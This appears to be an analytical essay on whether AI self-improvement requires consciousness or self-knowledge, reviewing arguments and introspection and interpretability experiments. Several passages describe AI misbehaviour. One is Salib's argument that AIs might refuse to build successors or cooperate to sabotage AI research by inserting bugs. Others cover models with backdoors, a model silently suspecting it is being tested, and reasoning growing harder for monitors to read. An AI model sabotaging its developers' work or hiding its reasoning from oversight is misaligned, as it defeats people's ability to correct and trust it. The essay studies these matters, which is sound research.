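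Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case against the evidence from benchmarks. They cite OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model couldn't solve reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, along with signs that models had seen some of the answers in training. But Landgrebe and Smith grant that bad tests don't prove their thesis. The lack of a guarantee that a model will cope with new situations also doesn't prove that it will fail in them.

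They provide evidence against step 1, writing that practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness, dominates human behaviour and forms the basis of the rest. If so, much of what makes people capable isn't conscious.

### Whose self?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Salvaggio is mainly concerned with where new ideas and good judgement would come from. Many copies of one model tend to settle on the same tasks, and without anything to redirect them, the result may resemble microphone feedback. The question of what the "self" is also matters for the claim that self-improvement needs self-awareness, because it isn't obvious whose awareness would be needed.

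If the self is a single model, then little self-improvement is going on, because a model's work mostly improves its successor.

If the self is the whole series of models, it is hard to say what in the series would be self-aware. A model that helps train its successor is studying a different system, much as a doctor examines a patient. The doctor has to know about the patient's body, and being aware of her own doesn't help much. The successor may closely resemble the model, so knowledge of one could help with the other, but that is a reason to want self-knowledge, not consciousness.

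The "self" in self-improvement could also be the company. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement as something that AI agents, people, automated tests and computers can carry out together, without any one AI rewriting itself. This is the kind of self-improvement that exists today, and it includes many conscious people with wants of their own, so step 2 is false of it. A critic could fairly answer that this isn't *AI* improving itself, and that the problem will arise when the people leave. But then the critic has to name something the people were doing that required consciousness. The obvious candidates are choosing goals and judging results, and whether AI can do those is a question about its abilities, which experiments can test.

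### An AI with reasons to refuse

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI with goals of its own, and enough self-knowledge to recognize them, would have good reason not to build a better AI. On this view, self-awareness makes self-improvement less likely. Salib uses words like "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act, so the argument doesn't require consciousness.

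People worry about superintelligent AI for three main reasons. A highly capable system could have almost any goal, almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and nobody knows how to give it the right goal reliably. Salib points out that an AI considering building a more capable successor is in the same position as people.

The AI couldn't pass on its values just by copying its own reward into the successor. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and in training it comes to value bending metal into the right shape. It then trains a stronger AI with the same reward. The new AI discovers that casting clips is faster, and comes to value casting. The developers would call this an improvement, but to the first AI, the successor is a powerful competitor for metal.

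Something like the first half of this story has happened in experiments. Researchers trained an AI in a virtual world to open chests, and opening each chest used up one key. There were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When they moved the AI to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had apparently learned to value keys, even though nobody had rewarded it for collecting them.

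An AI's behavior would depend on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving AI, recognizing the risk, and making a successor share its goals. Salib thinks recognizing the risk is easiest, since most people can follow the argument. Few people can improve on the best AI, and nobody has worked out how to give it the right goals. AI would therefore recognize the risk before it could improve itself, and progress would level off at about the human level, "at least if AIs have their way". Salib also suggests that several AIs might cooperate to stop people from building stronger ones, for example by adding bugs to their code.

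The most obvious reply is that AIs may not get to decide whether AI is improved. Salib grants that people might continue the work without their help. A company could also retrain or discard any model that refused to work on its successor, and would tend to end up with models that don't refuse. Salib also sets aside AI that people use to improve AI but that has no basic model of its own goals, calling this "a serious danger" outside the scope of the argument. Much present AI research may fall under that exclusion.

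Refusing to build a successor can also make an AI less likely to achieve its goal. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of achieving its goal by itself, and a stronger successor with the same goal would have an 80 percent chance. Even if a successor with a different goal would leave no chance of success, building one is worth the risk as long as the chance that it shares the goal is above one in eight. If people are going to replace the AI in six months anyway, its own chance may be close to zero, and building a successor would be worth the risk at even lower odds. Salib notes that an AI that cared about its goal and not about its own survival might gladly accept replacement if it could be sure its successor shared that goal.

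Some improvements carry less risk. An AI could make the software that runs it more efficient without changing what it has learned, which would let it run more copies of itself on the same chips. Salib replies that the copies might compete, because an AI rewarded for the paperclips it makes may value only its own. But an AI might just as well learn to value paperclips regardless of who makes them.

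Salib found in 2024 that GPT-4 could readily explain why an AI should be wary of building a stronger one. Yet Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research on new models, so being able to explain the danger has evidently not stopped models from helping to build their successors. This is only weak evidence against Salib, because today's models may have no lasting goals of their own to protect. If Searle or Landgrebe and Smith are right, no computer will ever have such goals, so none will have a reason to refuse to help build a stronger one.

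## Self-knowledge as a technical requirement

The objection is stronger if it leaves consciousness out. A mechanic who has no idea how an engine works can only swap parts at random, and most random swaps make the engine worse. A system that rewrites itself seems to be in the same position unless it has an accurate description of itself. The argument goes like this:

1. A system can keep improving itself only if it has good reasons for its changes, because most random changes do harm.
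2. Having good reasons for a change takes an accurate description of the thing that will change.
3. In self-improvement, that thing is the system itself.
4. So a system can keep improving itself only if it holds and uses an accurate description of itself.

Nothing here depends on inner experience, and engineers can check whether a system has such a description.

### Seed AI

Believers in the singularity once accepted this requirement. LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits Yudkowsky with the term "seed AI", which means a general AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. It might start with very little intelligence and eventually surpass ours. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) took a single seed AI as the default scenario. For safety planning, he recommended assuming that it would understand its own goal system and could reach superintelligence in weeks or hours.

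Other writers linked self-improvement to self-modelling. In 1966 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, predicted rapid evolution once a machine "improves both itself and its model of itself", in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that goal-seeking systems will tend both to model their own operation and to improve themselves. His argument leaves open whether they could improve without such a model.

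A seed AI would be a program written by people, so reading its code would explain much of what it did. A language model, by contrast, runs on fairly short code, and most of its ability lies in weights that nobody wrote and nobody fully understands. It could therefore have a perfect copy of itself without understanding how it works.

### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann began working on a related puzzle in the late 1940s. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, but living things reproduce and, over many generations, evolve into more complicated forms. Von Neumann concluded that "there exists a critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative", meaning that each machine can make only simpler ones. Machines above that threshold can make others as complicated as themselves or more so, and the process can become "explosive". He never defined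 complication exactly, but he roughly meant the ability to do difficult things. He was sure that the threshold had to do with self-reproduction.

To show that a machine could reproduce itself, von Neumann imagined one floating among spare parts. It has a constructor that can build any machine from a description, a copier, a controller, and a tape that describes all three. As Zhang and colleagues explain, it reproduces in three steps:

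1. The controller has the copier duplicate the tape.
2. The constructor follows one copy and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
3. The controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

Von Neumann used the tape in two ways. The constructor follows its instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The tape therefore doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would in turn need its own description, and so on forever. Cells use DNA in the same two ways.

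The design also allows evolution. If the machine has an extra part that the tape also describes, a random change to that part's description passes to all the machine's descendants and is occasionally an improvement. The machine needs its description to pass on improvements, but it doesn't need to understand it or foresee which changes will help.

### A program with access to its own code

Software can use the same trick. Consider this instruction:

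Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes it out again in full. The words in quotation marks serve as the tape, and the words before them serve as the machine. A quine is a program that prints its own code in this way.

The second recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, generalizes the trick. Kleene proved that for any procedure that turns programs into other programs and always finishes, some program does exactly the same thing before and after the procedure changes it. For example, suppose the procedure turns any code x into a program that prints x. The theorem guarantees a program, e, that does the same thing as "print e", so e prints itself. In practice, a programmer can write any program as if its own code were available to it.

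Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct what they call an introspective self-improvement program. It works in a loop:

1. The program recovers its own complete code.
2. It simulates that code for a limited number of steps.
3. An evaluator scores what happened in the simulation.
4. A modifier uses the score to write a new version of the code.
5. The new version runs next and repeats the loop.

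The limit in step 2 is necessary because some programs never stop, and Kleene's theorem covers only procedures that always finish.

The equation in the paper's main text describes something slightly different, a program that behaves exactly like its own modified version. The modification could make such a program faster but could never change its answers. Kleene's theorem does yield the intended program when applied to a procedure that turns any code x into a program that outputs the modified version of x.

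Zhang and colleagues don't specify how the evaluator and modifier work. The modifier could use random mutation or reinforcement learning. If the evaluator and modifier both rely on proofs, the program is equivalent to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The hard part of self-improvement is finding and recognizing good changes, and Kleene's theorem doesn't help with either.

### What the proofs establish

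One of the paper's theorems is that a program of this kind can turn itself into any other program in a finite number of steps. It can therefore change every part of itself, including the part that makes the changes. Zhang and colleagues infer that a safety rule in the program's code can't be permanent, and that a permanent rule has to be stored where the program can't change it.

In the proof, the evaluator accepts everything, and the modifier goes through all possible strings of symbols in order until it reaches the desired code, which it then installs. This method would reach a broken program as surely as a good one, so the proof does not establish unlimited self-improvement.

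A second theorem, closer to the objection, shows that a finite program needs a description of itself if it can deliberately make any possible change to any part of itself and still keep that ability. Such a program can also make the empty change, which amounts to writing out its entire code. No finite text can contain a complete copy of itself plus something more, so the program must generate its code from a stored description, as the self-printing instruction does.

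The theorem applies only to programs that can change everything about themselves, and improvement doesn't require that. The genetic code, the table that cells use to translate DNA into proteins, has hardly changed in billions of years, yet evolution produced the human brain. The theorem doesn't cover a system that could rewrite 99 percent of itself, and such a system might improve enormously.

It also assumes that the program gets none of its own code from outside. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model doesn't need an internal self-description if an operator gives it its own weights, but they reply that such a system isn't autonomous because it depends on outside support. However, AI companies store their models as files, so a system with permission to open its own files can get a complete and exact description of itself, and its dependence on a file system would do little to prevent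 an intelligence explosion.

### The hypothesis about language models

Zhang and colleagues' central conjecture is that there is an "introspection threshold", analogous to von Neumann's. A system below it would stall or accumulate errors when it tried to improve itself, while one above it could keep improving without people. They define introspection as the ability to simulate one's own workings well enough to find and fix faults. They have no numerical measure of this ability and leave open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual.

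Their evidence is that current self-improvement loops tend to stall, and they suggest this happens because the models' self-descriptions are too crude to predict what a change will do. But they also grant that model collapse would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. Poor feedback is probably a better explanation for the stalling, since developers improved self-correction by training models on problems with checkable answers, without requiring them to simulate themselves.

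Zhang and colleagues also argue that today's language models lack the necessary access to themselves. A model has far too many weights to fit in the text it can consider at once, and an approximate self-description might introduce errors that grow with every cycle. But the model doesn't have to consider all its weights at once, because it can write a program that processes them piece by piece. For example, a trillion weights of two bytes each take up two terabytes, and a short program could halve that by rounding every weight to one byte, often with little loss of ability. The program would have to read every weight, but it would work without any information about what each one does.

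Access to one's own code isn't sufficient for continued improvement either. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster and is then run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20 percent faster and the second 3 percent, and after a few more it would find nothing left to improve. The program has all the information it needs about its own code but only a limited set of methods for improving it.

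### Whether a system could understand itself

If self-improvement required full self-understanding, it might be impossible. A squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and Yampolskiy suggests that every mind may be too complicated to understand itself. A system that understood itself at first could lose that understanding as it grew more complex. Yampolskiy adds that a system would need all its memory to model itself, leaving no room for the result. Any extra memory would become part of the system, which would then have to model that memory too.

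Self-printing programs show that a system can contain a complete description of itself without an infinite regress, but they don't show that the system would understand the description. A system can avoid most of the problem of modeling itself by running a modified copy on another computer and measuring how well the copy performs, which doesn't require it to model the disk that stores the results.

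AI developers already improve models this way, without being able to explain how the models work. Training uses the exact value of every weight but no account of what the weights do. So step 2 of the objection holds only in a weak sense. The improver needs some accurate information about what it is changing, such as a file it can edit and tests it can trust, but it doesn't need an explanation of how the model works.

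### Knowing how one learns

A system might instead need to know what it can do and how it learns. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue for this. Metacognition is monitoring and steering one's own thinking and learning. They divide it into three components, which they illustrate with an athlete taking up a new sport:

- **Metacognitive knowledge** covers one's abilities, the demands of the task and the available ways of learning. The athlete knows that she has endurance but lacks agility, and that the new sport requires ball skills.
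- **Metacognitive planning** means deciding what to learn and how. She plans drills that go from simple to complex.
- **Metacognitive evaluation** means checking whether the plan works and changing it if it doesn't. She tracks how many of her passes succeed, and finds a coach when practising alone stops helping.

Every self-improving system needs something to perform these functions. Liu and van der Schaar call metacognition extrinsic if people or a fixed outside procedure perform them, and intrinsic if the agent does. They argue that extrinsic metacognition fails in two situations. First, a procedure that worked in one field may not work when the agent moves to another. For example, training on reasoning that leads to correct answers works for mathematics but may not help an agent learn fine movements. Second, the agent may outgrow the procedure as it improves. If it becomes much better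 at solving problems than at checking its solutions, a fixed loop in which it checks its own work will stop helping.

Liu and van der Schaar's best evidence is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It keeps track of its skills, chooses its own next task, and saves each new skill as code. It did better than versions with outside guidance, including one that followed a curriculum designed by an expert. However, this was a single game, and Voyager's method of learning never changed. Another of their examples, a simulated town whose inhabitants reflect on their experiences and change their plans, wasn't mainly about acquiring abilities. They acknowledge that their hypothesis still needs systematic studies.

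They also don't recommend leaving everything to the agent, which might get stuck in an unproductive loop or drift away from what people want. They would have people and agents share the work, perhaps with people setting the goals and the agent managing its own learning. Their title therefore claims only that some degree of intrinsic metacognition is required.

Their argument doesn't establish even that. Both failures come from using a fixed procedure, but an outside procedure can change. A second AI could watch the first one learn, notice that a training method had stopped working, and replace it. The learner would then have adaptive supervision without knowing anything about itself.

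### Improving oneself and building a successor

Step 3 of the objection fails for most AI development because models mostly work on their successors. Yampolskiy suggested in 2015 that a self-improving system is really trying to create "a different system" that achieves the same goals better.

Suppose a model designs a successor with a new kind of network. It needs research papers, training code, and measurements from small experiments, all of which are about the successor or about training in general. A rival company's model with the same materials and skill could do the job equally well without any special knowledge of the first model. The first model therefore doesn't need self-knowledge to do the job.

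Self-knowledge could still affect what the model tries to do. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) examines whether five models, when allowed to configure a successor, would train it as their own continuation, as their subordinate, or to follow the operator. A model that regards its successor as another self has a reason to reproduce itself instead of following its instructions. This affects whether people can trust AI with building its successors, but a model could build a better successor with or without that view.

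### What self-knowledge would still add

Self-knowledge could greatly reduce the computation needed for improvement, for example by helping a model choose what to practise. Suppose a model always solves 500 of 1,000 problems, never solves 300, and sometimes solves 200. In one common training method, the model makes several attempts at each problem and learns only when some succeed and others fail. At eight attempts per problem, the full set takes 8,000 attempts. If the model could pick out the 200 useful problems in advance, it would need only 1,600. An outside program could find many of the same problems from earlier scores, but it would have no scores for new problems.

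Self-knowledge could also help a system find its faults. Liu and colleagues point out that a weakness in an AI agent can come from any of its components or from how they interact. With five components, an engineer might need to test each one and all ten pairs. An agent that could tell it had failed because it never retrieved a stored fact would make most of those tests unnecessary, though a log of its actions would often show the same thing. Introspection would help most with faults the log doesn't show, such as a guess the model presented as certain. A wrong self-diagnosis could be worse than none, since it would misdirect the tests.

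A third use is knowing when to stop. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied gave up on their approaches too early. An agent that follows a fixed rule, such as stopping after three failed attempts, will sometimes quit too soon and sometimes waste money. An agent that could accurately predict its own progress would do better than one following any such rule.

These savings would strengthen the self-improvement loop by getting more improvement from the same compute. If each model could also identify its own weaknesses better than the last, the savings could grow over time. But this is a difference of degree, and a system without these savings could make up for some of the waste by running more experiments.

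### Full autonomy

Whether full autonomy requires self-knowledge depends on what autonomy means. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes autonomous self-improvement as AI doing much of the work with limited human direction, and explicitly allows it to rely on human infrastructure. An AI autonomous in this sense could read its own weights from a company's servers, so it would not need an internal description of itself. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the system gets no description of itself from outside. Such a system needs an internal one to be able to rewrite every part of itself.

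In practice, a lack of access may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of self-knowledge. A company that rents out a model usually doesn't let it open the file containing its weights. Such a model could describe its own abilities perfectly and still be unable to edit itself. It would have to obtain the file or train a different model.

When people no longer direct an AI's improvement, something else must track what the current model can do, choose its training, and judge the results. Other AIs could do this work, with one testing the model, another planning its training, and a third building its successor. Self-knowledge is therefore useful to an individual model, but required only if that model has to do all of this alone.

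## How well current models know themselves

Nobody has a test for whether an AI is conscious, but researchers can measure how much it knows about itself. If "self-awareness" means this kind of self-knowledge, language models have some, though it is patchy and often unreliable.

### Why asking a model isn't enough

Language models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so they can give a convincing account of an inner life whether or not it is true. Even a true statement may not come from introspection. For example, a model can correctly describe itself as a transformer just because its developers trained it to say so.

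An experiment on introspection has to show that the model's answer depends on the state it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study first released in 2025, sets four conditions:

1. The model's description of its internal state is accurate.
2. The description depends on that state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
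3. The influence runs inside the network. A model that works out its state by rereading its own earlier output doesn't count.
4. The model registers the state as its own before describing it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it is inclined to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and then blurt out the word.

Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the last condition.

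Siyuan Song and colleagues proposed a different standard in 2025, which Zhang and colleagues describe in their review. Under this standard, a model introspects only if it can learn about its own states more reliably or more easily than an outside observer could. The test is demanding, but it suits the question of self-improvement, because a system would gain little from introspecting if a second AI could find out the same things just as easily.

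Self-knowledge can come from sources other than introspection. Someone who learns from a blood test that they are low in iron knows something useful about themselves, even if they never felt it.

### Knowing what one knows

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models answer questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was correct. They also trained models to predict, before trying, whether they could answer a question correctly. Larger models were better at judging their answers. The advance predictions carried over partly to new kinds of questions but were less well calibrated on them.

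A model that gets 60 percent of questions right and reports 60 percent confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help separate the right answers from the wrong ones. To choose what to practise, a model needs confidence that varies with its actual chance of success on each problem.

There is some evidence that internal states play a part. Zhang and colleagues report in their review that Javier Ferrando and colleagues found patterns inside a model that distinguish people and things it knows about from those it doesn't. Changing those patterns changed how often the model made things up. But the review also cites Mark Steyvers and Megan Peters, who attribute well-calibrated confidence to surface regularities in the text rather than to any monitoring of the model's own thinking. A model might be unsure about a question because questions worded like that are usually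 hard. Such confidence could be enough to guide the model's practice, but an outside program could learn the same regularities.

### Predicting and describing its own behaviour

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model has information about itself that an observer can't learn from its behaviour. They trained one model to predict how it would respond in hypothetical situations, such as which of two options it would choose. They then trained a second model on the same record of the first one's behaviour. The first model still predicted its own responses better than the second did, so it apparently had information that the second lacked. Binder and colleagues found this advantage on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

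Song and colleagues got the opposite result for knowledge of language. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can measure which of two sentences is more natural to the model without asking it. Song and colleagues compared these probabilities with 21 models' answers to questions about grammar. If the models were introspecting, each one's answers should have matched its own probabilities better than a very similar model's probabilities, but they didn't. In another 2025 study, Song and colleagues asked models about their "temperature", the setting that controls how random their output is. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

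The two sets of results may be compatible, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behaviour, whereas Song and colleagues mostly tested models without such training. A network could contain information about the model's behaviour that does not affect the model's descriptions of itself.

Jan Betley and colleagues found a stronger connection in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky economic choices or writing insecure code, without describing it. When the models were asked about themselves, their answers described them as risk-taking or their code as insecure. Some models could also detect that they had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a certain trigger sets off. The models' earlier training data couldn't have described these tendencies, because the experiment created them.

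That rules out simple repetition but doesn't prove the models examined themselves. Training on risky choices might push a model towards playing a reckless character who takes risks and admits to it. The self-description would then be accurate even if the model had never examined itself.

Self-knowledge can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Arjun Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models could tell their own writing from that of humans or other models better than chance. The better a model was at this, the more it favoured its own writing. In a loop where a model judges its own work, such self-recognition would make its judgments worse.

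### Planting a thought

The most direct experiments change a model's internal state and then see whether it notices. As text passes through the layers of a network, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers, called activations. Lindsey used this to plant concepts in nine of Anthropic's Claude models:

1. Ask the model to tell you about a word, such as "bread", and record its activations just before it replies.
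2. Subtract its average activations for many other words. What remains is a pattern that roughly stands for "bread".
3. In a new conversation, explain that researchers can inject thoughts into the model, and ask whether it detects one.
4. In some trials, add the pattern to the activations in one layer while the model answers.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. A model that mentioned the concept first could have inferred the injection from its own output.

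The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials with an injection. In 100 trials without one, none of the nine models claimed to detect an injection, so lucky guessing is unlikely to explain the successes. The 20 percent figure is for the injection layer and strength that worked best, so the models did worse under most other settings.

Lindsey tested whether injections simply push models towards saying yes by repeating them while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The models didn't say yes more often. Opus 4.1 also still reported injections in 18 percent of 50 trials when the instructions let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it didn't need to claim a detection to talk about the planted concept.

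The model often failed to notice weak injections, and very strong ones made it produce nonsense. Sometimes it denied an injection that was plainly affecting it. When the injected concept was "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections beforehand, only two of 50 trials suggested introspection.

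Models also described what the injections felt like, for example as an intrusion from outside. Lindsey verified only the detection and the name of the concept, and warns that the models may have invented the rest. He makes no claim about subjective experience.

Another experiment tested whether a model uses its internal states without being asked to. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's response as if the model had written it. When asked about it afterwards, the model said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's activations from before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. It had apparently checked the word against a record of what it had been about to say. This is closer to a useful ability, because a system looking for its own mistakes needs to distinguish a bad plan from a slip in carrying out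 a good one.

### Replications and doubts

Researchers have since repeated the injection experiment on models whose weights anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500 concepts and concentrated on Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion weights. The results differed greatly between versions of the model:

| Version of Gemma 3 | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports one when there isn't |
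|---|---|---|
| Before training as an assistant | about 40% | 42% |
| Standard assistant | 11% | 0% |
| Assistant with its tendency to refuse removed | 64% | 7% |

The untrained version said yes as often without an injection as with one, so it detected nothing. The standard assistant detected few injections but gave no false alarms. Removing its tendency to refuse requests raised detection nearly sixfold, probably because assistants also learn to deny having thoughts. Even then, the model both detected the injection and named the concept in only 24 percent of trials.

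Another model, OLMo, first showed detection when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. This step is routine in making an assistant and wasn't meant to teach introspection. Once a model has the ability, it seems fairly easy to strengthen. Adding a small set of trained numbers to Gemma raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts that weren't in the training data, with no increase in false alarms. So the low success rates in earlier experiments are a poor guide to what models could do with a little training.

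*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also traced how detection works. Some parts of the network produce "no" by default, and other parts respond to many kinds of disturbance by switching them off. Naming the concept relies on largely separate machinery in later layers. Naming is less impressive than detection, because adding a pattern for "bread" to a late layer makes a model more likely to say "bread" anyway.

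*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) extensively replicated Lindsey's experiment and examined the models' wrong guesses. The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, but there was still evidence of introspection after controlling for this. The models seem to detect that something has happened without reliably identifying what it was.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs that open models from the Qwen and Llama families could detect earlier injections. The signal was strongest partway through the network and faded in the final layers, so the models may hold more information about themselves than they express. Adding a document about introspection to the prompt helped one Qwen model but cut a large Llama model's accuracy from 75 to 38 percent. The paper also describes a criticism by other researchers, who found that models couldn't reliably tell tampering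 with their activations from a comparable oddity in the text they were reading. On this view, the models have a general sense that something is unusual but no special access to their own workings.

If the critics are right, the ability is of limited use for self-improvement, because detecting that something is wrong helps less than knowing which part has failed. But a system could still use a crude warning to decide when to run a check that takes more computation. All these figures come from models that companies have since replaced, so they may understate what the strongest models of December 2026 can do.

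### Reading a model from outside

A system could also get information about its internal state from a separate tool. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced one that translates activations into ordinary sentences, called a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. They start with a model they want to understand and make two modified copies of it:

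1. The first copy receives an activation from the original model and writes a short text about it.
2. The second copy sees only the text and tries to reconstruct the activation.
3. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the higher the first copy's reward.

The idea is that if someone can rebuild the activation from a text, the text must contain much of the activation's information. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

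A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked some explanations in other ways. After Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", the tool's text suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to describe a mouse, converted the difference back into activations, and added it to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, with the model often ending the poem in "mouse" or "house". The text had therefore captured, though imperfectly, something that influenced the model.

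The tool can also reveal things a model doesn't mention. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the tool indicated that Claude suspected it was being tested 16 percent of the time, although Claude never said so. In ordinary use, the figure was below 1 percent, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Anthropic also gave the tool to an AI investigating a model trained to have a hidden motive. The investigator found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the tool, and in less than 3 percent with other tools.

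Those are large improvements on a low base, and the tool's explanations can include invented details. Its explanation of the rabbit couplet included a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. An invented quotation can be checked against the text, but there is no such record of what a model was thinking. More training doesn't necessarily help. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that under the standard method the explanations became better at predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. A modified method kept the better predictions while limiting the unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the tools could catch a model silently fabricating something or being misled by a hint. Results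 on all their tests improved early in training, but some got worse with longer training.

The tool also uses a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens, or fragments of text, for every activation it reads. If it wrote 300 per activation, reading one activation for each token of a 10,000-token conversation would require writing three million tokens.

On December 3, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, announced that it had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving practical. Anthropic now uses monitors based on these translation tools on its working systems, though the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be a primary line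 of defence. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Anthropic made the change partly because models' accounts of their own reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that a model can become more capable while its statements about itself reveal less.

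### Supplying self-knowledge from outside

These tools can already help people improve a model that doesn't understand its own faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tools' explanations suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data and traced the problem to examples where someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

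An AI in charge of training could run the same tool on its own activations, or on its successor's, and decide what to fix without human help. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's activations before and after extra training. It could sometimes identify the purpose of that training before the new model had written anything. Betley and colleagues got similar information from models' descriptions of themselves. The activation method was worse than the best alternatives at detecting one kind of broad misbehaviour that can follow from narrow training.

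The tool's first component is a modified copy of the model, so it is debatable whether this knowledge comes from outside the model. The distinction hardly matters for self-improvement, as long as the information is accurate and reaches whatever is choosing the changes. However, the system does need access to its activations.

### Whether self-knowledge speeds up improvement

None of these experiments measured whether a model that knows itself better also improves faster. Zhang and colleagues, who think introspection may be the threshold for sustained self-improvement, devote a section of their review to models that use self-knowledge to improve. That section mentions only limited changes to code, with uncertain long-term effects, and cites no study that isolates the effect of self-knowledge.

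Such a study looks feasible. Researchers could take two copies of a model and train one to predict more accurately which problems it can solve. Each copy would then choose its own practice problems for several rounds, with the same amount of compute. For a third copy, an outside program that sees only past scores could choose the problems. If the copy with better self-knowledge learned faster than both of the others, introspection would provide useful information that testing alone can't. If the third copy learned just as fast, self-knowledge would be only one of several ways to get the same information.
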